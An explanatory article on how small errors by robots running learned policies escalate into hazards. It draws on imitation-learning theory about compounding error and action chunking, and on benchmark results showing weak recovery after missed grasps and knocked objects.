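# How small errors in embodied AI escalate into hazardous behavior

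## Robots run by learned policies, and the path from error to harm

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car. For decades, engineers programmed a robot's movements by hand, with a separate routine for each job. Many newer robots instead run a *policy*, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. These robots now fold laundry, make espresso and take out the trash, but they also make mistakes, such as missing an object they try to grip or knocking something off a shelf with an elbow. Usually the task just fails. Sometimes, though, the robot keeps moving in a situation its training never covered, and its later movements do more damage than the first mistake could have.

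Humanoids are the most visible of these machines. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than 60% of them for entertainment, data production and research. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that the firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the total since January to over 38,000. A shipped humanoid may not be working under a learned policy, and the counts leave out plain robot arms, which also run such policies.

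### The control loop

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, document the full loop of one recent system, from the company Physical Intelligence. Its robots include a wheeled machine with two arms. Each arm ends in a two-fingered gripper with a camera at the wrist; a third camera faces forward and a fourth backward. Two or three times a second, the loop goes round:

1. The cameras and joint sensors deliver current images and joint angles. The policy also receives a few earlier frames, spaced a second apart, and an instruction in words.
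2. From these inputs the policy predicts 50 small movements in a row. Such a sequence, which comes from one observation and runs in part or in full before the policy uses a new one, is an *action chunk*.
3. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 movements, then switches to a new chunk that rests on newer images.
4. A low-level controller turns each movement into motor commands.

The controller is the simplest part. Ai and colleagues use a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which in its textbook form computes a motor torque τ = Kp(q* − q) − Kd·v, where q* is the target joint angle output by the policy, q is the actual angle, v is the joint's speed, and Kp and Kd are constants. The further the joint lags behind its target, the harder the motor pushes. The formula has no term for glasses, plates or people, so if the target lies on the far side of an obstacle, the motor pushes against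 the obstacle.

Chunks let a large model keep up with a moving arm, but the robot then moves on old information. At 50 steps per second, 15 to 25 steps last 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Prediction also takes time. Ai and colleagues trained the model to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so the last movements of a chunk can rest on images about three quarters of a second old. In *RoboQuest* (2026), where simulated robots search for and inspect objects, the policy runs for a full second before it predicts again. A glass that slides off a 90-centimeter counter reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds, so it could land before the next prediction.

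The policy often gets its instructions from a planner, typically a language model that also takes images, which breaks a broad instruction into steps. In π0.7, the planner turns "clean the kitchen" into subtasks such as "open the fridge door". A separate image model can then draw what the scene should look like shortly afterwards, and the policy works toward that picture. The system redraws the picture when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. If a glass tips over between redraws, the policy can still be working toward a picture in which the glass is upright.

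### Learning by copying

Most policies of this kind learn largely by *behavior cloning*, which is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task, often by remote control. The recording pairs the sensor readings at each moment with the movements the person made next, and training adjusts the policy to predict those movements. Formally, training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to maximize the average of log πθ(a | o, c) over the recordings, where o is the recent observations, c is the instruction, and a is the next stretch of movements.

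So a policy scores well when it gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. The formula has no term for consequences such as a broken glass, and the policy will avoid glasses only to the extent that the demonstrators did and training captured the habit.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy built on a model that has already learned from images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. π0.7 starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters and adds a smaller network, with 860 million, that produces the action chunks. The vision-language model provides knowledge that no robot recording contains. When Ai and colleagues tested their robot with requests like "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", it handled such phrasings better than the company's earlier models did.

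π0.7 also goes beyond plain copying of good demonstrations. Its training data include clumsy and failed attempts, with labels for speed, for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and for whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. In use, the prompt always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues credit the messier data with making the policy more robust, since they show more of the states that a task can get into. When they left out the data from the robots' own earlier test runs, performance dropped on every task in the comparison.

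A situation is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the situations in the training data, so training gives little assurance about what the policy will do. The policy may still succeed. Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, and it followed instructions there with a high success rate. There is also no sharp border between familiar and unfamiliar situations. They write that with data this broad, it is generally hard to quantify how novel a test instruction is.

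Comparing a cloned policy's predicted actions with demonstrated ones is a common check, but it is of little use for judging how the policy will act after an error. In *RoboQuest*, the predicted action chunks accounted for 96.5% of the variance in the demonstrated movements, but the comparison used frames from the demonstrations. A robot that has knocked over a glass may next see a scene that appears in no demonstration.

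### Error, failure, hazard and harm

Everyday talk about robots "failing" runs together four different things.

An *error* is a departure from the intended course of a task, such as a missed grasp or a knocked object. The first error in a run is the *initial error*. A *failed task* is one whose goal the robot does not reach. A *hazard* is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a knife sticking out over the edge of a counter. *Harm* is injury or damage. It includes minor damage such as a chipped glass, but robots are a safety problem mostly because they can injure people.

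An error does not always make a task fail, since the robot may grasp again. A failed task does not always create a hazard, and a hazard does no harm if nobody comes near it. A task can also succeed and still leave a hazard behind, which researchers have measured in some detail.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, built 97 simulated scenes, each with a direct but unsafe way to reach the goal and at least one safe way. In one of them the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. A policy that just moves the can lets the bottle fall and still completes the task. Luo and colleagues ran four policies 30 times in every scene and scored task success and safety separately. Out of every 100 runs under the plain instruction:

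| | No safety violation | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | about 10 | about 24 |
| Failed the task | about 20 | about 46 |

In these scenes, 71% of successful runs were unsafe, as were 69% of failed runs, so task success was almost no guide to safety. When the instruction named the specific danger, fewer runs succeeded, and 73% of those that did were still unsafe.

These rates measure violations such as toppling a stack of cans, not injuries, and the scenes were designed to be risky. The evaluators register contacts as light as 0.1 newton, about the weight of ten grams. The result supports the narrower claim that a success rate is not a substitute for a safety record.

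Robots that drive rather than grasp show a similar gap between completing a task and doing it safely. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) examined six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful episodes included a collision. The usual simulator setting masked the problem by letting agents slide along whatever they hit. When Pham made obstacles block the agents instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) measures harm more directly, by computing the damage a robot does to itself and its surroundings during household tasks, separately from whether it finishes them.

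Researchers have measured harmless failures less, probably because they seem too obvious to count. Most failed tasks, such as an empty gripper or a half-folded shirt, injure nobody. This is a judgment based on what ordinary failures involve, since published success rates usually don't record whether anyone got hurt, but it is hard to see how anyone could run a robotics lab if it were false. An explanation of how robots come to hurt people therefore has to cover *escalation*, in which a robot's own later actions turn an initial error into a hazard, and why a few errors escalate when most do not.

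### Five links, in a kitchen

Suppose a two-armed robot at a kitchen counter has been told to put the dishes in the sink. Its planner has issued the subtask "pick up the plate". A half-full glass stands just in front of the plate, and a person is drying cutlery an arm's length away.

1. Initial error. The predicted path runs two centimeters too low, and on its way to the plate the gripper clips the glass.
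2. Changed scene. The glass tips without breaking, rolls against the rim of the plate and stays there. Water spreads over the counter. The demonstrations showed upright glasses and dry plates, so the next camera image is out of distribution, or close to it.
3. Wrong next action. The policy produces another action chunk, as it does for any image. The chunk resembles the one for an ordinary plate, and the gripper closes on the plate with the glass wedged against it.
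4. Lost safety margin. The arm lifts the load and swings toward the sink, past the person. The grip is poor, the glass is under strain, and there is less distance and less time in which to stop. This is a hazard.
5. Harm. The glass breaks and cuts the person's hand.

Escalation is the middle of this chain, from the changed scene to the lost margin. After the second link, the robot is in a *failure state*, meaning that continuing its original movements will no longer get the plate cleanly into the sink. Nobody is in danger yet. A person would move the glass at this point, and if the robot stopped, the only result would be a wet counter.

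The sequence from error to harm can stop at any step. The glass may wobble and stay upright. Training may have included enough spills for the policy to set the glass aside, or the person may have left the room. Once an error has happened, the probability of harm by this route is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it: that the scene changes in a way that matters, that the next action is wrong, that the wrong action uses up the margin, and that harm follows. If each were one half (a number chosen only for illustration), one error in sixteen would end in harm.

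Harm can also occur without an error escalating. If the glass had shattered at the first touch and cut someone, the error would have caused the injury directly. In the coffee can example, the policy carries out the instructed movement competently, and the danger was present in the scene from the start. Luo and colleagues' violation rates combine such cases with others, so they cannot be used to measure how often errors escalate.

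Why the middle links between error and harm should hold is a question for experiments, but there is a general argument for expecting them to. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and of their failures, points out that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, because small differences in position or contact change the outcome. For example, closing the gripper is right when a plate stands alone but wrong when a glass is resting against it. The survey adds that a robot's modules rarely pass on how uncertain they are. The perception module may have located the glass only roughly, but the controller still receives a definite target and drives toward it at the usual speed, when it would have been wiser to slow down or take another image. Accident theorists use the term "coupling" for how quickly a disturbance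 in one part of such a system reaches the next.

The second and third links can also repeat, a process researchers call compounding error. A wrong movement changes the scene again, the policy bases its next prediction on the changed scene, and each pass can take the robot further from anything in its demonstrations.

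## How one wrong action leads a policy into situations it never learned

Behavior cloning trains a policy on the situations a demonstrator encountered, but when the policy runs, it faces situations that result from its own actions. These are nearly the same as the training situations while the policy copies the demonstrator well. After an error, they can become less and less like them, and the damage depends mostly on whether the robot returns to situations similar to those it trained on.

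### One slip in a thousand

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the basic result in 2010, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates it. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (the worst possible). If the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, its expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

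One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the robot can take its first wrong action, and the other from the number of steps the consequences can last. The probability that a first wrong action occurs during the task is at most Tε. After it, the robot may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where ε no longer applies. The proof therefore assumes the maximum cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

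Suppose ε is 0.001 and T is 500, which is ten seconds of motion at 50 steps per second. The bound is then 250 steps' worth of extra cost. If the robot never repairs a slip, it is off course at step t with probability 1 − 0.999^t, which adds up to an average of about 107 of the 500 steps. Most runs (61%) contain no slip, and in the rest the robot stays off course from its first slip to the end. If the robot repairs each slip in ten steps, it spends only about 5 steps off course on average, since the average run contains half a slip. Doubling the task to 1,000 steps raises the average time off course to about 368 steps without repair and 10 steps with it.

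Both robots have the same error rate on the expert's states, so a test on recorded demonstrations could not tell them apart.

The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction, in which a program predicts each item from the one before. If the program makes one mistake per thousand predictions when given the correct previous item, their formula gives about 92 mistakes in a sequence of 500 when the program has to rely on its own previous predictions.

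### The price of a slip, and DAgger

The harm a wrong action does depends on how hard it is to undo. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, in any situation the policy gets into, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the kitchen example, an expert who finds the glass lying against the plate can set it upright and carry on, so u is a few seconds' worth of steps. If the glass has shattered over the dishes, the rest of the task may be lost, and u can be as large as T.

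The extra cost is then at most uTε. To see why, we can start with a run in which the expert performs every step, then let the policy perform the first step, the first two, and so on up to all T. Each change replaces the expert's action with the policy's at one step. The two actions differ with probability ε on average, and a difference adds at most u to the cost. With u = 10 and the earlier numbers, the bound is 5 steps.

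However, ε now means the error rate in the situations *the policy* gets into, which behavior cloning neither measures nor minimizes. Even if an expert could easily set a fallen glass upright, that doesn't help the policy if none of the demonstrations contain a fallen glass.

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to close this gap:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
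2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

In the early rounds the expert can share control, so that a bad first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. If no policy of the chosen type can handle both ordinary situations and those that follow mistakes, ε stays large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited runs in every round, neither of which holds for a large neural network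 on a real robot.

DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. It collects data while the partly trained policy is acting, which in a kitchen means letting the robot knock over glasses. In recovery training on real robots, a person often takes the controls instead of labeling each movement.

### Small deviations that grow

So far we have treated each action as either right or wrong. That suits a game with a few buttons, but a robot's commanded joint angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. It is off by a fraction of a degree, and the outcome depends on whether such deviations die out or grow.

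Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitating policy's errors can grow exponentially even in settings that look benign. In their settings, the expert is smooth and acts without randomness, and the physical systems are exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at every step, both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it. The result concerns "simple" policies, which take similar actions in similar situations, react only to the current state, and add the same randomness, if any, in every state.

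The theorem describes a family of such problems in which a simple policy can copy the expert closely on the expert's own states. But for any learning algorithm that returns simple policies, the family contains a problem where the loss in actual use is at least about 1.05^T times the best achievable copying error, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^T doubles every 14 steps and passes 130 after 100 steps. The probability of such a large loss stays above a constant, so it is not limited to rare runs. As long as the algorithm cannot gather new data, the result holds however it uses the demonstrations, including for reinforcement learning on the recorded data.

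The proof uses two systems whose states can vary in two directions, say forward and sideways. The systems look identical in the demonstrations, which vary only in the forward direction. The learner has to copy what it sees there, but its policy will also respond to sideways deviations with some strength *a*, and the demonstrations don't show what *a* should be. With one choice of the constants in the proof, every step multiplies a sideways deviation by 1.4 + *a* in the first system and by *a* − 0.9 in the second.

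A deviation dies out only if its factor lies between −1 and 1. The two factors always differ by 2.3, which is more than the width of that interval, so whatever the value of *a*, the deviation grows in at least one of the systems. The best compromise is *a* = −0.25, which makes it grow by 15% per step in both. Each expert avoids this because its response fits its own system. The first uses *a* = −1.4 and the second *a* = 0.9, and either cancels the deviation at once. In the other system, either response would multiply the size of the deviation by 2.3 at every step.

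Similarly, if a demonstrator always carries a plate level, the demonstrations contain no examples of which way to turn the wrist when the plate tilts.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the stable system they had constructed. Random movements eventually did better than every learned policy they tried, because the system kept settling by itself and the random errors did not build up. During training, the learned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose.

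If the system is unstable to begin with, the factor becomes 2^T and applies to every kind of policy, provided the state has enough dimensions. In the stable case there are ways out:

- **Spread-out data.** If the expert's states vary enough in every direction, the demonstrations show how to respond to a sideways deviation. Plain behavior cloning then works, with a bound that grows only in proportion to T.
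- **Richer policies.** A policy with memory can try a correction, see how the system responds and work out which system it is in. A policy can also pick at random between the two experts' corrections. Each try has an even chance of cancelling the deviation, although an unlucky run goes a long way off before one succeeds.

Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a movement in small steps, also did better than a plain network in the simulations. They improved further when they executed several actions at a time.

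This is a worst-case result, and the 1.05 comes from a system constructed to prove it. It shows that a stable robot and accurate imitation are not always enough to keep errors from growing, but it doesn't estimate how fast they would grow in an ordinary kitchen.

### When longer tasks are no harder

A year earlier, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, had reached a much more cheerful conclusion. They studied cloning with the usual objective, the log-probability of the demonstrated actions. For an expert who acts without randomness, they proved that with probability 1 − δ the policy's reward falls short of the expert's by at most

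8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and R is the most reward a run can earn. The number of steps does not appear. If a run earns 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, the bound for a task of 5,000 steps is the same as for one of 50. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T, so the bound grows too, but in proportion to T rather than to its square.

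The older proof starts from the error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead use the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a run. The policy's run and the expert's are identical until the first departure, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever of them is in control, and demonstrations are enough to estimate it. Their proof then counts the entire reward of any run with a departure as lost, and does not assume that the robot can recover.

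This result holds only if the expert's policy is among those that training can choose from and the learned policy uses the same parameters at every step. Practically all policies in use meet the second condition, but with separate parameters for each step, the guaranteed error would again depend on T. If the expert acts with some randomness, as people do, the guaranteed error generally shrinks with the square root of n, much more slowly than with a deterministic expert.

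Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same conditions, no method that keeps asking the expert for labels, as DAgger does, can improve on the bound in general, even when a wrong action sets the policy back only one step. They still expect such methods to have benefits that current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture, for instance when the network cannot represent the expert exactly.

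Both results can be true because Foster and colleagues' argument needs the policy to agree *exactly* with the expert. A policy can do that when choosing a chess move or the next word of a text, but practically never when setting a joint angle. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with smooth functions on an interval. From n samples, one can learn such a function to within about 1/n and still have no chance of hitting its exact value at a new point. If any mismatch counts as an error, the policy departs from the expert at the first step of every run, and the bound counts every run as a complete failure. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding error is itself a small deviation and can grow exponentially.

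One of Foster and colleagues' experiments did use continuous actions, with a simulated two-legged walker. There too, the shortfall did not depend on the length of the run. Exponential growth is therefore possible but not inevitable for a robot with good copying scores.

### Why action chunks help

Robots controlled by models such as π0.7 carry out part of an action chunk before they use new images. Policies trained on human demonstrations usually succeed more often when they execute several steps at a time, up to a point, even though this gives the robot fewer chances to correct its errors. Researchers disagree about why executing several steps helps.

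*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains this by stability. In the example with the two systems, each system settles down if left alone, but the imperfect policy's reactions keep driving it away. A robot in the middle of a chunk does not react, so an earlier deviation has time to die out. The paper proves that if the system settles by itself, chunks above a certain length keep the error in use within a constant multiple of the copying error, however long the task. The required length is short because it grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The robot has to execute the long chunk, not just predict it, for this result to hold.

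A robot arm settles by itself largely because its low-level controller pulls the joints toward their targets whatever the policy does next. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) treats the strength of that pull, the controller's gain, as one of the variables that determine how cloning errors propagate. Without such a controller, action chunks can make things worse. Zhang and colleagues found them disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that does not settle by itself.

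For such systems, they recommend spreading out the training data by adding random noise to the expert's movements during demonstrations, while recording the actions the expert intended. The policy then learns how the expert recovers from small deviations. With enough noise, this method did about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, without the need to run a partly trained policy first.

The low-level controller steadies only the arm. Zhang and colleagues call a system stable if two runs with the same commands end up in the same state even when they start in slightly different states. This guarantee can cover small deviations on the way to the plate, but it no longer holds once the glass falls over, because that run does not end up in the same state as one in which the glass is still standing.

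Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the usual explanations. A popular explanation is that chunking leaves a policy fewer decisions to get wrong. To test this, they built *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These policies make as many decisions as a policy without chunks. The table gives success rates in percent for the best chunk length or delay on each benchmark. Libero-90 is a set of 90 simulated household-style tasks, and the other two rows are hard tasks from Robomimic, another simulated benchmark.

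| | New observation every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay did better than chunks, so having fewer decisions cannot explain the difference there. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why old observations help. First, people pause and react late, and in these recordings the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one did. Second, fewer errors had built up by the time of an older observation, so it looks more like the training data. In their worst-case analysis, error over T steps grows like 2^T without a delay and at most like (k+1)^(T/k) with chunks or delays of k steps. For 20 steps and k = 10, these factors are about a million and 121. When each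 action directly sets the arm's position, error grows much more slowly, around T² without a delay and T²/k with one.

On Tool Hang and Transport, a fixed delay recovered only part of the gain. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an ensemble effect. A policy that predicts chunks learns to predict each action from many earlier observations, and combining many imperfect predictors usually works better than relying on one. When they picked the delay at random at every step, which uses all of these predictors, the policy succeeded almost as often as one that predicts chunks. They found the same pattern in three tasks on a real robot arm, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, with 50 trials per method.

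These experiments ran at 15 to 20 steps per second. At 50 to 60 steps per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunked ones unless they executed actions in groups of five. π0.7 runs at 50 steps per second, so the delay explanation may not apply to it unchanged.

A third account puts less weight on compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that chunks mainly make up for short memory, by committing the robot to one plan for a while. Many policies see only the last one or two frames, so they cannot tell how long a demonstrator has been pausing or which of two plans is under way. If they choose a new action at every step, they may hover over a table leg and repeatedly line up the gripper without ever grasping it.

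To test this, Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrators with scripted ones whose actions depended only on what the policy could see. Executing one step at a time then worked best, or nearly so, on all four simulated tasks. Compounding error did matter on a furniture assembly task with only 100 demonstrations, and the best policy there executed four steps at a time. With 200 or more demonstrations, it had little effect. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, in which an expert corrects failed runs from a marked moment onward, hardly changed the best number of steps to execute at a time. Policies trained on human demonstrations also did best when they took a new observation at every step or nearly every step, provided they had a long enough memory.

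This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even with a memoryless expert and full information about the scene. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the small training set or the expert's success rate of about 70% explains the difference. Both accounts could be correct, and compounding error probably matters more where data are scarce. Data are usually scarce for situations after a mishap, since few demonstrations contain a fallen glass. Zeng and colleagues' experiments also test what makes long chunks worthwhile, which is a narrower question than how many failures start with a compounding error.

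### Off course is not the same as dangerous

These theorems all bound either the cost of the task or the distance from the expert's path. Ross and colleagues, Simchowitz and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues cap each step's contribution at 1, while Foster and colleagues cap the reward of a run. A step can contribute the full 1 whether the arm hangs idle over the counter or presses broken glass into someone's hand. The 107 steps off course in the first example last about two seconds, and the calculation is the same whether the robot spends them stalled or swinging a plate past a person.

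To include harm in the formula, one can score a run 1 if the robot injures someone and 0 otherwise. The same reasoning then shows that the policy's chance of injuring someone exceeds the expert's by at most the chance of any slip, which is 39% with the numbers above. This bound is correct but useless because it counts every slip as an injury. A tighter bound would have to account for how close the person is, how fast the arm is moving and what it is holding, which none of these bounds does. A gripper two centimeters too low is equally far from the expert's path whether it is over a bare counter or behind a glass.

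## What robots do after a missed grasp or a knocked object

The error bounds for behavior cloning do not specify what a policy does once it is off course. Researchers can find out by putting a robot into the situation that follows an error and letting the policy continue. In most such trials the robot never completes the task, and its chance of success depends heavily on how much the error has changed the scene.

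### Restarting from a failure

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 failure states for *LIBERO-Recover* from LIBERO, a family of 130 simulated tabletop tasks on which the best policies now succeed almost every time. They ran six policies and kept the runs that went wrong, without moving objects or injecting faults. A vision-language model marked where each run left its intended course and rated how serious the failure was, and four people experienced in steering robots reviewed its labels. The simulator can restore every saved state, so any policy can start from it.

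Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four levels, according to what the robot would have to do to get the task back on track:

| Level | Example | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | The gripper misses a bowl, which stays where it was | 33% |
| Adapt the action | A juice carton has fallen on its side and needs a different grasp | 22% |
| Restore the object | A failed grasp has displaced a bowl, and the robot has to reposition it before going on | 14% |
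| Clear the surroundings | A bowl now blocks the way to the wine bottle that the robot should fetch | 3% |

A recovery counts only if the robot completes the original task within 520 steps, or 26 seconds. The robot gets ten trials from each state, with the objects shifted by up to two centimeters. The gripper starts fully closed in half of the trials. The rates in the table are plain averages over the six policies and LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

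In every group of tasks, all six policies did worse with a blocked path (the bottom of the table) than with a simple repeat (the top). On LIBERO-100, the largest group, none of them recovered when something was in the way. The results between these two extremes are less consistent. On the tasks about spatial relations, for instance, policies restored a displaced object slightly more often than they adapted a grasp.

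In the kitchen example, the glass lying against the plate belongs to the hardest level, because the robot was only told about the plate and has to move the glass before it can safely continue. The 3% is therefore a better guide to that situation than the 33%.

A robot policy's ordinary success rate is a poor guide to how well it performs after a failure. Wan2-Policy, which builds on a video-generation model, scored 14.4 percentage points higher than GR00T N1.5 on the normal LIBERO-100 tasks but 5 points lower after failures.

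The absolute rates are less reliable than the order of the levels. Liu and colleagues chose the scenarios because policies had failed in them, so they are unlikely to include fumbled grasps that a policy corrected on its own. The rates therefore probably understate how often robots recover from errors in general.

The six policies are named after well-known models, but the team rebuilt them in a common framework, in some cases with different language models, and trained them on about 6,200 LIBERO demonstrations. A company's own model with far broader training might do better. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT also have identical entries, down to the decimal, in seven of the 16 cells of the results table. Independent tests are unlikely to produce so many exact matches, so it is safer to rely on the overall pattern than on any single cell.

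### How the situation gets worse

A failed run often continues for some time, and the later the policy has to take over, the worse it does. Liu and colleagues split each run into the time before the failure, the failure itself, and the aftermath, which begins when the scene has settled or the robot has stopped attempting the original action. On LIBERO-100, the models' average success rate fell from 26.2% to 0.3% as runs passed into the aftermath. For LIBERO-Object the rate went from 38.3% down to 5.0%, for LIBERO-Goal from 35.5% down to 4.0%, and for LIBERO-Spatial from 15.0% down to 6.7%. Success was lower in the aftermath than during the failure.

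In one run, GR00T had to stack one black bowl on another. The team saved the simulator's state every 20 steps, or once a second, then restarted the policy from each saved state. The robot could still complete the task from the first two states, which came before the failure, but it failed from all the later ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that repeated unsuccessful contact drives the robot into less and less familiar situations. This matches the compounding error that theory predicts, but the errors involve whole objects rather than fractions of a degree. Selection may explain part of the fall, because runs in which the robot recovers early contribute no late failure states, leaving only the runs that kept going wrong. Although it is only one run, the bowl-stacking run avoids this problem because it follows a single sequence of events.

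### Errors on real arms

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) studied errors that real robots made on their own. They used the SO-101, a cheap open-source arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints. After training on 100 demonstrations per task, each of four policies attempted each of four tasks 20 times, for a total of 320 runs. Three of the policies are VLAs, and the fourth, ACT, learned by behavior cloning without a pretrained vision-language model.

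Success ranged from 70–95% for moving a pen across the table to 0–10% for sorting blocks by color. Yu and Qiu labeled what went wrong in the failed runs. In a *repetition loop*, the robot repeats movements without making progress. In a *state mismatch*, it continues as if an earlier action had worked, for example by trying to carry an object it never picked up.

| | Successful runs | Unstable grasp | Repetition loop | State mismatch | Recoveries |
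|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 94% | 92% | 98% | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 93% | 94% | 70% | 1 of 31 |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 8 of 39 |
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 91% | 91% | 46% | 8 of 26 |

The percentages are shares of each policy's failed runs. Yu and Qiu write that each failed run received one main label, but the counts show that most runs received several. Nearly every failure involved both a bad grasp and a loop. A fourth type, imprecise positioning, appeared in no more than 15% of each policy's failures.

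Together the four policies recovered in 19 of 127 opportunities, or 15%. The differences between them are uncertain because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for π0.5 runs from about 17% to 50%, which includes Wall-X's rate of 21%. Yu and Qiu count fewer opportunities than failed runs for three of the four policies, so their tally must leave out some errors. If the robot had no realistic chance of recovering from those errors, the true recovery rates are lower.

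Recovery depended at least as much on the task as on the policy. Eleven of the 19 recoveries came from packing snacks into a box, where dropping a snack usually doesn't affect the rest of the task. In color sorting, the policies recovered once in 39 opportunities.

### Carrying on with an empty gripper

In one of Liu and colleagues' recordings, the robot fails to grasp a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In another, the robot is told to open the top drawer of a cabinet. It never gets a proper hold on the drawer and then makes a placing motion near the plate.

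Behavior cloning does little to teach a policy to check whether a grasp has worked. In successful demonstrations, the person always lifts after closing the gripper, so the rule "after closing, lift" is correct throughout the training data. After a miss, the arm's joint angles are almost the same as after a good grasp, and the camera images may differ only in a small patch between the fingers. A policy can score nearly perfectly on the demonstrations without using that patch.

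Tests with rearranged scenes also suggest that policies repeat motions from training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *APT* results on a variant of LIBERO that swaps the positions of objects or names a different object in the instruction, so that replaying a training motion cannot succeed. OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% in every setting. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a learned shortcut in which the policy matches a familiar image to a familiar movement and ignores the instruction. An object the robot has knocked aside is also in an unfamiliar place.

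A robot can also get stuck after a missed grasp. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which a simulated two-armed robot on wheels performs household tasks that take several minutes each. One of the entry's most common failures was to miss an object and close the gripper on air. The robot could not continue because the training demonstrations contained almost no examples of reopening the gripper after closing it.

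How the organizers recorded the demonstrations contributed to the problem. Whenever the person steering the robot failed at a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step, which erased the mistake from the recording. Larchenko and colleagues write that small deviations from these idealized runs often made the policy freeze or move at random.

One simple fix was a rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage of the task where it never closed in the demonstrations. On selected tasks with many missed grasps, this rule alone roughly doubled the success rate. The policy evidently could grasp many of these objects on a second attempt, but it didn't react to the miss on its own.

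A robot that gets stuck after a missed grasp mostly wastes time. The bigger concern is a robot that carries on as if it had grasped the object. If the gripper is empty, it may only open over a plate and release nothing, but if it has caught the rim of a glass, the same lifting motion takes the glass along.

### Repeating what failed

More than 90% of each policy's failed runs on the SO-101 contained a repetition loop. In one scene recorded by Liu and colleagues, a juice carton and a moka pot fall on their sides. The policy keeps trying grasps suited to upright objects, and after several attempts the gripper's path drifts further from the target. In another scene, the policy repeatedly reaches for cream cheese and hits the bowl right beside it each time. It never moves the bowl aside, although its training included demonstrations of recovery. When a bowl blocks the wine bottle, the robot goes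 straight for the bottle and pushes the objects further out of place.

If a policy reacts only to the current observation and always picks the same action for it, a failed grasp that leaves everything unchanged will put it in a loop, because it sees the same observation and tries the same grasp again. Most current policies include some randomness, which varies the attempts slightly. Larchenko and colleagues found that this variation worked surprisingly well when the robot had to search for something, though it could also send the robot back and forth over the same area.

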